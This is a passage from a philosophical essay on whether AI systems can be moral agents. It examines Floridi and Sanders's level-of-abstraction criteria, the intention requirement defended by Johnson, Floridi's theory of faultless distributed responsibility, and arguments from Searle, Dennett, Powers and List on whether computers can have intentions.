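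Floridi and Sanders also appeal to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. They say that a consequentialist would count human beings as moral agents even at a level where they looked like zombies, because they would still increase or reduce welfare. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri think that consequentialists, Kantians and virtue ethicists all assume the standard view of moral agency and differ only over how to assess what an agent does. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri's position is stronger, at least for consequentialists who tell people to choose the act with the best results, since only a being that can choose could follow that advice.

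Floridi and Sanders answer the objection that machines are not free by saying that artificial agents are non-deterministic and could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. The chess example is a problem for the first claim, because captures look random to the spectator only because he cannot see the whole board. If a program looks non-deterministic only because the observer has left out whatever fixes its next step, that appearance reflects the observer's ignorance and does not show that the program is free. The second claim assumes that the program makes choices, which a critic who doubts that it is free will also doubt.

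### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders think the only objection with real force is that nobody can hold a machine responsible. They agree that praising or blaming a program would be ridiculous, but they think a program can be a moral agent just by being accountable, which they define as being the source of a good or bad outcome. To be responsible as well, it must have the right intentional states.

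So Floridi and Sanders keep intentional states but move them from the definition of a moral agent to the definition of a morally responsible one. Johnson could accept much of this and reply that her "moral agent" is their "morally responsible agent".

Floridi and Sanders would answer that the difference is more than verbal, because people make moral evaluations where nobody is responsible. Besides the rescue dog, they mention parents, who morally evaluate the actions of children too young to be responsible for them. Oedipus tried hard not to kill his father or marry his mother, but did both without knowing it. Floridi and Sanders describe him as a moral agent without responsibility.

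Each of these examples involves a being with a mind, however. Oedipus meant to kill the stranger he met on the road, and a small child means to pull the cat's tail. Defenders of the intention requirement already accept that a being with a mind can do good or harm without deserving praise or blame. The examples support that claim, but they don't show that something without a mind could be a moral agent.

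Floridi and Sanders model the correction of accountable programs on how societies censure people. Between modifying a program and deleting it, they add the step of disconnecting it from the rest of the network, and they note that antivirus software already offers something similar. They also think that most of the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional body for computer scientists, would make sense as part of an artificial agent's specification. Yet they compare re-engineering a harmful program to raising the banks of a river, and nobody would call the river accountable.

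### Morality as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and morally evil if some action violates it. A *threshold function* takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns another value, usually a number. People agree in advance on a limit, called the *tolerance*. At that level, the agent is good if the number never exceeds the tolerance. For an email filter, the number might be the percentage of messages it wrongly blocks or lets through. For a hospital thermostat, it might measure how far the patients' well-being is from what it should be.

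The recruitment program can serve as an example, with made-up numbers rather than Amazon's. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the program shortlists 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The ratio of the women's shortlisting rate to the men's is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The company has decided that this ratio must be at least 0.8, so the program violates the threshold.

Floridi and Sanders's definition uses a number that must not exceed a limit, so we can use the ratio's shortfall from 1 instead of the ratio itself. The shortfall is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the tolerance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Since 0.4 is more than 0.2, the program is morally evil at this level. If it had shortlisted 40 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, and the program would have been morally good.

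The calculation is easy, but somebody first has to make several choices, including when to check the ratio. The definition requires the ratio to stay within the tolerance at all times. If the program shortlists the first man and then rejects the first woman, the ratio is zero and the program counts as evil after two CVs. A sensible company would wait for a whole batch, but would then have to decide how big a batch should be.

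Someone also has to choose what to measure. The program could pass by shortlisting only 37 men, since 30 ÷ 37 is about 0.81, but this would leave thirteen men worse off without helping any women. If the company did not record applicants' sex, the ratio would not exist at its level of abstraction, and the program could not violate the threshold however it treated women.

Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that people set the tolerance, using their ethical judgement. A threshold chosen this way can still be useful, as speed limits are. But it is then hard to see why we should call the program good or evil, when we could just say that its results are acceptable or unacceptable to the people who chose the threshold.

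They also imagine a company that sells a computer game based on something like Menace. They say the software behaves unethically if it still loses after it has had enough time to learn, because a game that is too easy to beat might fail in the market. They admit the example is contrived. But if losing at noughts and crosses can be a moral failing, the threshold seems to measure whether a product works as its makers want, not whether it is morally good.

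### The same program with its code in view

Suppose the imaginary recruitment program keeps learning from the company's hiring decisions. In January it gives a CV containing the word "women's" three stars, and in February it gives an identical CV two. A recruiter sees only the CVs and the stars. At her level, the program is interactive because CVs go in and ratings come out. It is autonomous because it updates itself overnight, when no CVs are coming in. It is also adaptive because the rule that links CVs to stars seems to have changed. Since a low rating can harm an applicant, the program is a moral agent.

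An engineer can also see that the program starts every CV at three stars and adds a weight for the word "women's". The weight was 0 in January and −1 in February. She can see the procedure that changes the weight after each round of hiring, and neither that procedure nor the rule for adding the weight has changed. At her level, the weight is part of the program's state, so a change in the weight alone does not make the program adaptive. The program is therefore not an agent, and so not a moral agent, at that level, although nobody has altered its code.

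The engineer does not need to understand what she sees. A large neural network may have billions of weights that nobody can interpret, but each is a number that someone can record, which is enough to make it an observable.

Floridi and Sanders accept this result. They think a level with hidden code is appropriate for most modern software, because users cannot inspect the code. But then a company could make its program a moral agent by keeping the code secret, and if the code leaked, the program could stop being a moral agent for anyone who read it.

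Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, argue against Floridi and Sanders by distinguishing the user's view of a program from the designer's view. They consider programs that work from a table. If a program cannot modify its table, they argue that the designer can distinguish it from a human being, that it is not a moral agent, and that the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They then consider a program that can modify the whole table and has its own versions of learning and intentionality. Even if this program meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions, they argue, its designer still has a strong moral responsibility.

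Floridi and Sanders already agree that an agent at one level may not be an agent at another, so the argument about unmodifiable tables does not refute them by itself. Grodzinsky and colleagues also need a reason to let the designer's view overrule the user's. One reason, at least when we are asking who should answer for some harm, is that the designer can usually see better what is causing it and is better able to fix it. The claim about modifiable tables is compatible with Floridi and Sanders's account, since they too think that people who create artificial agents have a special responsibility for them.

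A defender of Floridi and Sanders could reply that people, too, might not count as agents if observed closely enough. If scientists could observe everything that happens in a brain, learning might turn out to be a change of state under fixed laws, and the person would no longer count as adaptive at that level. We would still consider that person a moral agent. Likewise, the program isn't an agent at the engineer's level, but that is no reason to deny that it is one at the recruiter's.

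This reply is fair, but if a woman is still a moral agent however closely anyone looks at her brain, looking adaptive from a distance is probably not what makes her one.

### Does the agency belong to the program?

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri accuse Floridi of inferring that something really is a moral agent from the claim that it is one at some level. A self-driving car looks like a decision-maker at some level, but describing it that way does not give it a mind. They think a level of abstraction is a tool for describing things and cannot settle what those things are. Floridi and Sanders nearly concede this in their companion paper, where they agree that the idea of levels in reality itself may be untenable and defend only levels of observation.

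Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also report a 2008 objection by Johnson and K. W. Miller, who argue that morality already has its own level of abstraction, with its own concepts and criteria. On their view, nobody can replace this level with a more abstract one without an independent reason. Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, denies that there are natural levels and thinks the one Floridi and Sanders construct for morality is too artificial and too simple.

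Floridi and Sanders answer the charge that any level is as good as another by saying that some levels are more informative, more coherent or better at explaining things. But the engineer's level is more informative than the recruiter's and explains more, and the program is not an agent at the engineer's level. They could say that the recruiter's level suits the recruiter's purposes, but then whether the program is a moral agent would depend on somebody's purposes.

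Other readers disagree about what the account claims. Figà-Talamanca takes the criteria to describe internal properties that a system has or lacks regardless of how anyone interprets it. This is hard to reconcile with Floridi and Sanders's statement that agenthood depends on a level of abstraction. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) defend the opposite view, that agency emerges from social interactions rather than being located in an individual, and can vary with the observer. They add that there may be an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are agents, since this can shift blame from a company to its model.

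The most plausible version of Floridi and Sanders's view lies between these two. Once someone has fixed the observables, whether a program meets the criteria is a matter of fact, just as a person's height in metres is. But we can convert metres into feet because both measure the same height, whereas we cannot convert "agent" into "not an agent". The recruitment program does look adaptive to anyone who cannot see its weights, but that is partly a fact about who can see what, which seems a poor basis for calling something a moral agent.

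Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri conclude that the standard account is still better. They answer the objection that it is merely a human-centred prejudice by arguing, much as Johnson would, that acting is more than behaving. This is a good answer if moral agents must act in Johnson's sense. Floridi and Sanders could avoid it by dropping the word "action" and talking only about good and bad effects, but they would then have to explain why the source of those effects is an *agent*.

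### Agency without intelligence

In later work Floridi puts more weight on agency than on morality. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, discusses large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that produce text from statistical patterns in their training text. He says that they do not think, reason or understand, and that with them we have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. He contrasts this new form of agency with a sea wave, which makes a difference but cannot learn to make a better one. The contrast depends on something very like adaptability, and he cites his 2004 paper with Sanders for the idea of artificial agency.

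Some of Floridi's evidence has dated. He shows ChatGPT failing to name the only daughter of Laura's mother, and remarks that such errors tend not to last. His main claim doesn't depend on these errors, because he doesn't treat success as a sign of understanding. An undated lecture announcement from Moritz College of Law, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, reports his view that AI systems act effectively and with serious consequences, but without understanding or intention. Floridi and Johnson therefore agree on the facts about intention but disagree about whether those facts matter for moral agency.

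In the 2023 article, Floridi does not answer the critics of the earlier account. He calls AI a form of agency without mentioning a level of abstraction, the step that Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri object to. He also does not argue that language models are *moral* agents. A program that learns to act successfully without understanding anything may well be something new that deserves a name. To show that it is a moral agent, he would still need the 2004 definition, under which any agent that can cause good or evil is a moral agent.

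## Do intention-based accounts of moral agency fail for AI systems?

Floridi and Sanders define moral agency without mentioning intentions, but nobody has to adopt their definition. To persuade someone like Johnson, a critic has to show that something is wrong with requiring intentions. Three arguments try to do this, and they concern minds that nobody can see into, programs whose effects nobody predicted, and harms that many people cause together without meaning to.

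### The argument from other minds

Nobody can see another person's intentions, and philosophers have long asked how anyone can know that other people have minds at all. This is the *problem of other minds*. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, uses it against Johnson, and he later published a version of the argument as *Do others mind?*. In outline, he argues:

1. We should not make something a condition of moral agency unless we can establish that human beings meet it.
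2. We cannot establish that other human beings have intentions, because we observe only their behaviour.
3. So if we required intentions, we could not count other human beings as moral agents.
4. Any acceptable theory must count them as moral agents.
5. So we should not require intentions, and should go by what we can observe.

Tollon largely adopts Floridi and Sanders's three criteria instead. His example of an agent is an email filter that learns which messages its user wants.

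The first premise is false because something can matter even if it is hard to detect, as Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri argued against Floridi and Sanders. For most of history, nobody could prove who a child's father was, but people did not conclude that being a father meant looking like the child.

Whether the second premise is true depends on how much evidence we ask for. Tollon is right that we cannot prove "with certainty" that other people have mental states, but we cannot prove with certainty that an email filter has learned anything either. We infer that its rule has changed because it now blocks messages it used to let through. If that inference is good enough for the filter, it is hard to see why we should require stronger evidence for intentions.

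Intentions are also easier to detect than feelings. Suppose a woman buys a ticket to Leeds for Thursday, packs a bag and moves her dentist's appointment to Friday. It would be unreasonable to doubt that she intends to travel, even without knowing how she feels about Leeds. The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans, which organise what people do and guide their further deliberation. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) cites his account to show that intention can be analysed without immediately bringing in experience, and Semler uses it in a similar way. A sceptic can still doubt whether the woman experiences anything, but that doubt affects the intention requirement only if intentions have to be felt.

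We have better evidence of intentions in other people than in machines. Each of us knows that we sometimes decide to do something and then do it. Other people have brains and upbringings much like ours, so it is reasonable to think that their similar behaviour has similar causes. Tollon mentions this inference "from our own case" only to point out that it guarantees nothing.

A machine that behaves as we do has a very different construction and history. If engineers trained it on human writing, it may produce the words "I intend to help" simply because people often write such things. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, expect people to feel more pressure to credit machines with intentions as the machines' behaviour becomes more human. They reject the assumption behind this pressure, that only what a system does matters. None of this proves that a machine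 has no intentions, though, because each of us has only our own case to generalise from, and a machine can be like us in some ways and not others.

Tollon also concedes more than his conclusion suggests. He says that inner states may help determine what is a moral agent, and that any account which counts humans as moral agents must require at least *apparent* inner states of the right kind. Most people would not say that an email filter appears to intend anything when it moves a message to junk, so the filter might fail this requirement even though it meets the criteria he adopts.

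His appeal to functionalism has a similar problem. *Functionalism* is the theory that a state is mental because of the part it plays in a system, not because of what the system is made of. Functionalists accept that people have intentions and offer a theory of what intentions are. Someone could accept that theory and still hold that a moral agent must have intentions.

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, report a less drastic way to deal with the problem of other minds, proposed by Johansson. Johansson accepts that moral agency requires beliefs and desires, but thinks we should treat something as if it had them when it shows the outward signs we usually rely on. Behdadi and Munthe point out that this weakens the case for redefining moral agency, since we can keep a mental requirement and go on judging by signs as we always have. The difficulty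 is knowing when the signs are reliable, because signs that are reliable in one setting can mislead in another where imitations are common.

### Going by appearances

Coeckelbergh wants us to stop asking what lies behind appearances. He thinks even courts go by appearances when they reconstruct a crime and imagine themselves in the positions of the people involved. He says some reconstructions are more adequate than others, so we can go by appearances without accepting every judgment.

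But it is unclear what makes one reconstruction more adequate than another. Suppose a witness sees a man shove a stranger, and a doctor later finds that the man was having a seizure. A jury that hears both accounts drops its first impression because it cares whether he meant to do it. Coeckelbergh could reply that the doctor's findings are appearances too, and that the jury's new view fits more of them. But then a robot's blueprints should count as appearances too, and a robot that looks sorry may no longer seem sorry to someone who has read how its makers designed its face.

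Coeckelbergh's account relies on intentions too. He says we would be justified in holding machines virtually responsible for what they "seem to intend to do to us". To apply his test, we still have to know what an intention is and what having one looks like.

The first of his two further concessions is that *virtual* responsibility justifies only virtual blame and punishment. Designers could build a robot that looked unhappy when people blamed it, but he doubts this would do much good. It might satisfy a desire for revenge without hurting anyone, but he thinks it would probably make society less humane.

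The second is that neither pets nor the robots of 2009 seemed to him to be moral agents. Until somebody builds a machine that does, he says, we should blame users and designers for bad consequences unless they can show that they are not responsible.

He may have been wrong about how machines appear to most people. In the experiments described in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants ascribed rich psychological states to artificial agents and groups to the same degree as to individual humans. They could have made clear that a machine "knew" something only metaphorically, but they did not.

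These results support Coeckelbergh's view if what matters is how machines appear to people, but they don't support taking mental states out of morality. Ascribing an incriminating state of mind to a machine affected participants' moral judgements in the same way as ascribing one to a person. Participants were applying the ordinary standard, which takes states of mind into account, and were lenient about which things meet it.

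### Effects that nobody intended

Learning systems can do things that nobody who made or used them had in mind. As far as anyone knows, no engineer at Amazon told the recruitment program to mark down the word "women's", and no recruiter asked for it. Tollon expects that there may be cases in which no human being is morally responsible but a machine is. One might argue for this as follows:

1. Learning systems sometimes cause serious harm that their designers and users neither intended nor could have foreseen.
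2. On an intention-based account, harm is a moral matter only if somebody intended it.
3. So on such an account, this harm is not a moral matter.
4. But it plainly is one, and if no human being did wrong, the system must have.
5. So a system can be a moral agent without having intentions.

The first premise is probably true of some cases, but fewer than one might think. Somebody who lights a bonfire in a dry wood can foresee a forest fire without knowing which trees will burn. Engineers can likewise predict that a hiring program will copy patterns in past hiring, even if they can't predict which word it will pick up on. Behdadi and Munthe quote Grodzinsky and colleagues, who hold designers responsible even after a program has changed itself, because the constraints a designer builds in do much to determine what the program becomes.

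The second premise misstates the intention requirement. Johnson says that a moral agent must be able to intend things. That is a claim about who can do wrong, and it implies nothing about which harms matter. People raise money for earthquake victims, for example, without thinking that anyone intended the damage.

The fourth premise contains another mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She may not deserve blame, though she did cause the explosion. If she does not deserve blame, it does not follow that the switch does, because perhaps nobody does. A responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame, may be a serious problem, but it is not evidence that the machine is a moral agent.

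Unlike switches, programs can learn, and a critic might say that this difference is decisive. What a program learned may well explain why it did harm, which is a good reason to look inside the program for the cause and perhaps to retrain it. But Tollon needs a stronger conclusion, because he says that the machine may be *responsible*.

Even a definition of agency that suits machines may not make AI systems moral agents. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) discusses a "mechanistic" view, on which agency depends mainly on what actions something can take, and allows that AI systems may be agents in this sense. But it argues that a mechanistic agent is a *moral* agent only if others can hold it responsible, and that AI systems do not meet this condition.

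The argument is still partly right, because intentions are often a poor guide to where the harm is. If Amazon had looked for unfairness by asking its engineers what they intended, it might have found none. It would have done better to compare the scores the program gave to men and women.

### Harm from harmless acts

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) bases a theory of responsibility on a similar idea. He calls an action morally *loaded* if it is good or evil, and *neutral* if it has no moral weight, or too little to matter. A *distributed moral action* is a loaded action that results from individually neutral interactions. The network that produces it may include people, programs, and teams of people working through software.

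Suppose Alice turns on her lawn sprinkler on a hot evening while Bob fills a paddling pool. Neither does anything wrong, but together they lower the water pressure so much that firefighters cannot put out a fire down the road. Floridi thinks cases like this show that two morally neutral actions need not add up to a neutral one, though many philosophers would say they must.

He explains why intentions are little help here by pointing out that they do not spread from causes to effects:

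- If Alice means to cause *a*, and *a* causes *b*, it does not follow that Alice means to cause *b*.
- If Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause *C*.

Davidson's prowler illustrates the first point, since Davidson meant to flip the switch but not to alert anybody. The sprinkler and the paddling pool illustrate the second. (Floridi's word for what fails to spread is "intentionality", but he is talking about intention.) His argument can be shortened to five steps:

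1. Standard ethics assigns praise and blame to individuals for what they intended.
2. When neutral acts combine to cause harm, no individual intended the harm.
3. So standard ethics holds nobody responsible for it.
4. But the harm makes somebody or something worse off, and assigning responsibility could help to prevent it.
5. So ethics also needs a way of assigning responsibility that does not depend on intention.

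Floridi supports the fourth step by comparing ethics to cooking. Ethics can be about the cook, the cooking or the cooked, and he wants to start from the cooked, meaning whoever or whatever is on the receiving end. He imagines a simple system, rather like a vending machine, with four possible states, and stipulates that S1 is evil, S2 and S3 are neutral, and S4 is good. If some input moves the system from S2 to S1, we can tell that things have got worse without knowing who supplied the input or why. But we need to know which states are better than others, and Floridi assumes a ranking without arguing for it.

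### Responsibility for every node

Floridi proposes the following procedure:

1. Identify the distributed moral action.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as fully responsible by default.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat these steps until the outcome is satisfactory.

The third step is what he calls *faultless responsibility*. Responsibility belongs to each agent, not to the network as a whole, but an agent can escape it by showing that it had no part in what happened.

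He borrows the idea of sending responsibility back through a network from *backpropagation*, a method of training artificial neural networks. Information passes forward through layers of connected nodes to produce an output. If the output is wrong, the training procedure works backwards to find how much each connection's weight affected the error, and changes the weight accordingly. In the simple form Floridi describes, where *E* is the error and *w* is a weight:

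new *w* = old *w* − ∂*E*/∂*w*

For example, if a weight is 0.5 and the derivative is 0.2, the new weight is 0.3. If a slight change to a weight would not affect the error, the derivative is zero and the weight stays the same. Floridi says that in a society, laws, codes of conduct and incentives make the corrections.

The comparison is imperfect because backpropagation gives each weight its own correction, while Floridi by default holds every agent equally and fully responsible. He also suggests that responsibility could sometimes be proportional to an agent's ability to avoid the bad outcome, which is closer to how backpropagation works.

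He borrows *strict liability* from law, under which someone can be liable for damage without proof of fault, negligence or intention. He uses it as an inspiration and does not adopt the full legal doctrine. He borrows *common knowledge* from logic. A rule is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public announcement can make a rule common knowledge. If all the agents know that each of them will be responsible for the result, they may restrain themselves and one another, which may prevent the harm.

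### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi illustrates the procedure with two Dutch cases. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side if they do not endanger others. Suppose Alice and Bob are riding side by side and Carol joins them. Any two of them could ride safely, but three abreast are a hazard.

The distributed action is riding three abreast, and all three cyclists make up the network that caused it. Each is fully responsible by default, including Alice and Bob, who were there first. If any one of them drops back, only two are left side by side, which is allowed, so the procedure ends. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court likewise held each cyclist entirely responsible, because each could very easily put things right. Cyclists who know about the ruling have a reason to avoid joining two others or being joined by a third.

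In the other case, a fourth boat tied up alongside three others on the river Merwede, where Dutch law allowed no more than three to moor next to one another outside harbours. It took all four boats to break the limit, so by default all four would be responsible. But in 1931 the court held only the fourth responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to put things right. Floridi takes this to show that people can depart from the default when the circumstances call for it. He also imagines a third cyclist joining two who are chained together and on their way to a locksmith.

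Floridi accepts that it is sometimes unfair to hold people responsible for harm they did not intend, and he calls those cases tragic. In other cases, he says, common knowledge of the rule at least partly makes up for the lack of intention. He admits that this does not help everyone equally, since a successful executive can defy an immoral boss more easily than a young employee can. He rejects the charge that the scheme is unrealistic, because people already blame presidents and chief executives for the mistakes of those they lead.

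Excessive caution worries him more. A prudent cyclist might never ride beside anyone, and an imprudent one might rely on others to get out of the way. People might also give up useful projects for fear of being responsible for the results. He suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks, and points out that reckless people can still be blamed individually for their recklessness.

### Can a program be one of the nodes?

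The Dutch rulings do not support the idea that causing harm is enough for responsibility. Each boat helped to break the limit, just as each cyclist did, but the court treated the cases differently because of how easily those involved could put things right. That test is sensible for people, who can notice a problem, understand the rule and decide to move. The cyclists' case also involves wrongful intent, because once Carol has joined them, Alice and Bob can see that they are riding three abreast, and if they carry on, they do so knowingly.

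Floridi's first premise is also too strong. People already blame the man who forgets to test the water, even though he never intended to skip the test. A case like the sprinkler and the paddling pool, in which nobody was even careless, is difficult for standard ethics. Floridi's proposal does help there, because a public rule about watering on hot evenings would give Alice and Bob a reason to wait, but the rule would work by changing what they intend to do.

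His networks can also include programs, since he requires only that their agents meet roughly the three criteria he set out with Sanders. Every such agent is then, by default, fully morally responsible. This is surprising, because in 2004 he and Sanders thought it ridiculous to praise or blame a program. Floridi now describes the agents as "blameable/praisable", though he also says that the aim is to prevent evil, not to blame anyone. Perhaps he means only that people should correct a program that contributes to harm. If so, this is the old claim that programs are accountable, and distributed harm doesn't make it more persuasive.

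Strict liability is a poor model for responsible programs. Floridi notes that it most commonly applies to damage by animals and defective products. If a dog bites a postman, the dog causes the injury, but its keeper is liable. The paper's closest example to a test case is a footnote about the bots that made about 15% of all edits to Wikipedia in 2014. Floridi leaves the question of who is responsible for their mistakes to another article.

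Fritz and Brandt (2019) would reserve the word "agent" for human beings. They warn that calling technology an agent may leave people unable to work out properly who is responsible in complex networks. Floridi's scheme partly answers this worry. If two people and a program cause some harm, each person is fully responsible for it rather than for a share, so counting the program as an agent excuses neither of them. A company could still use the program as an excuse, but it would be misusing his theory.

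Of the three arguments, only the one from other minds is a direct objection to requiring intentions for moral agency, and it fails because a condition can be genuine even if it is hard to check. The argument from unforeseen effects is meant to reach the same conclusion, but the sound part of it shows only that harm can matter morally when nobody intended it. Floridi's argument about distributed harm is that an outcome can be of moral concern, and people can be made to answer for it, without anyone having intended it. Johnson can accept that unintended harm matters and that people should sometimes answer for it, and still hold that a being without intentions cannot be a moral agent.

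## Could a computer have intentions of its own?

If computers could have intentions, requiring intentions would not exclude them from moral agency. Johnson thinks no computer can have intentions. Several philosophers disagree, and computer scientists have recently been looking inside language models for something like a plan.

Displaying the words "I intend to finish by noon" doesn't show that a computer has an intention, because a sheet of paper can display them too. The question is whether a state of the machine could itself be an intention, or whether only the people who build and use it have intentions.

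### The man in the room

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer's symbols mean something only to us. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man finds the matching shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it gives as an answer and passes them back. The answers convince the people outside that they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle thought a computer is in the same position, because it too handles symbols only by their shape.

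If he is right, the answers have only derived intentionality. They are about something because Chinese speakers wrote the rulebook and read the answers. An intention has to be about what the agent aims to do, so if all of a computer's intentionality is derived, any intention we find in it is really ours.

Some critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, and so become the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Others suggest connecting the symbols to the world. Suppose a warehouse robot's camera switches on an internal signal when a box is in front of the robot, and the signal makes the robot's arm reach out. The signal is linked to boxes whether or not anybody reads it.

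This second reply seems better, at least for intentions, but it is hard to say how much of a link is enough. Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, cites a strict test from the philosopher John Haugeland, who thought nothing has original intentionality unless it can think about such things as its own thoughts, norms, or the difference between truth and error. A robot that grabs at a shadow has made a mistake by our standards, but to pass Haugeland's test it would have to be able to understand that it had made a mistake.

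Johnson attributes more intentionality, or "aboutness", to artefacts than Searle does, but like him she denies that they have intentions of their own. She says that artefacts have intentionality because their designers made them "poised to behave" in certain ways. A mousetrap is poised to snap when something touches the bait, and explaining why requires mentioning mice, but the trap has not decided to catch anything. On Johnson's view, a computer is a far more complicated case of the same thing.

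It is easy to deny that a mousetrap has intentions because it can do only one thing. Being poised to behave looks more like intending when a machine can reach the same result in many ways and switches between them when it meets obstacles. Johnson would say that such a machine is still only poised to behave, though in a more elaborate way. Her opponents need an account of intention that explains why it is doing more than that.

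### Dennett's stance

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher of mind, thought we should start from how we predict things. We use physics to predict where a stone will land, but that would be impractical for a chess program's next move, and few of us could follow the code. We do much better if we suppose that the program wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. By his test, quoted in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021), anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system. Dennett thought that if the chess program passes this test, there is no further question of whether it *really* wants to win.

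A marionette seems to be a counterexample to Dennett's view. If a good puppeteer makes it play an angry king, the audience can predict that it will strike the messenger, but the only intentions are the puppeteer's. Dennett's best answer is that this prediction works only while someone is holding the strings, whereas a chess program goes on playing sensibly without its programmers.

List thinks an entity is an agent if it really has certain states, and he prefers to treat successful prediction as evidence of those states, not as what constitutes them. This seems right. The puppet's audience has some evidence that the puppet is angry, but the strings are better evidence that it isn't. On List's view, a sceptic about computers can accept that the intentional stance works and still ask why it works.

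### Powers's computer with reasons

Powers, Johnson's former co-author, starts from almost the same account of action as she does but reaches the opposite conclusion. Like her, he accepts Davidson's view that reasons are causes. He proposes that a moral agent is anything that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. A computer would therefore be a moral agent if its own intentional states caused it to harm or benefit one.

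Powers gives the example of a weapon whose computer contains one state that represents Jones as standing at certain coordinates, another that represents him as someone to kill, and a command to use lethal force. If these states cause the computer to kill Jones while the software is running normally, Powers thinks we would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent, but not if it killed him because an electrical surge had flipped some switches. Similarly, a man who trips and hits Jones with a heavy object has not murdered him.

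To have intentions of its own, a computer would need *internal* intentional states, such as a person's beliefs and plans. Powers contrasts these with *external* ones, such as a warning on a screen. He accepts that early computers had only the external kind, but gives three reasons for thinking that computers could also have the internal kind.

He begins from materialism, the view that people are entirely physical, so they have no soul that a computer must lack. But this shows only that some physical things can have intentions. Stomachs are physical too, and it doesn't follow that a computer could digest food.

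He then asks what evidence anyone could have that a computer's states mean nothing to it. He rightly points out that if scientists scan a man's brain to find out why he has been behaving oddly, the images will not show his reasons, though he has some. Failing to find a reason among a computer's circuits is therefore poor evidence that it has none. But the same argument applies to a toaster, so the sceptic has nothing to explain away until there is some positive evidence that a computer's states mean something to it.

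His third argument is that intentional states do not require consciousness, and he offers a book as proof, since a book has contents and is not conscious. This is a bad example for him. By his own distinction, a book's contents are external, because they depend on writers and readers. The book shows that *derived* aboutness needs no consciousness, which nobody doubts. He would do better to mention a woman who has decided to sell her house. She still intends to sell it while she is in a dreamless sleep. (A critic like Véliz could point out that she is someone who wakes up.)

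Powers has shown that Johnson's own account of action does not rule out computers, but he has not shown that any computer satisfies it. He admits that his account is partly speculative, and he expects progress to be gradual.

### What companies and computers have in common

People say that Microsoft intends to increase its profits, though most don't think it has feelings. List argues that such talk of intentions is often literally true. He says that economists and political scientists can't make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents with aims. In his view, when we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property.

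It is tempting to reply that "Microsoft intends" is shorthand for what its managers intend. List points out that a group's attitudes can come apart from those of its members. For example, suppose that three directors agree to build a factory only if the site is safe, the loan is affordable and demand is strong. Each director doubts a different one of these. If they vote on each point separately, all three points pass by two votes to one:

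| | Site safe? | Loan affordable? | Demand strong? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Board, voting point by point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company's board might resolve to build a factory although no director thinks it should. If the company then hires builders and turns down other uses for the money, it seems fair to say that the company intends to build the factory.

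List thinks an *intentional agent* needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. It does not matter whether neurons, circuits or committees provide these. He concludes that sophisticated AI systems can be intentional agents, though he thinks being a *moral* agent takes more.

The comparison is useful against anyone who thinks that intentions require a brain or a single stream of consciousness, but it has two weaknesses as an argument about computers. One is that a company is made of people. Each director means something by her vote, so the company's intentionality might still derive from the directors', even if its decision matches nobody's opinion. A computer has no members from whom its intentionality could derive. List recognises this difference and argues from it that a computer could be *more* independent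 of human beings than a company is. That is true, but it doesn't explain where the computer's aims would come from.

The other weakness is that List's conditions mention something like beliefs and desires but not intentions. If intending is a separate state from believing and desiring, as Johnson and the later Davidson think, a thing might meet all three conditions without settling on a plan. Companies plainly settle on plans. Whether computers do is partly an empirical question, and we need a testable definition of intention to answer it.

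### A definition in symbols

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the thought that someone who intends an outcome would not have bothered to act if the act had made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this into a definition that applies to programs. Let π be the policy an agent follows, π′ another policy it could have followed, and *U* its utility, a number that measures how good a result is for the agent. Leaving out a refinement for outcomes that depend on chance, the agent intends the outcomes *O* if there is a set of outcomes *Y* such that:

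1. *Y* includes *O*.
2. E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π], where E stands for the expected value.
3. No smaller part of *Y* satisfies the second condition.

Suppose we guaranteed an agent certain results whatever it did. If some other policy would then be at least as good for it as the one it chose, those results were its reason for acting as it did.

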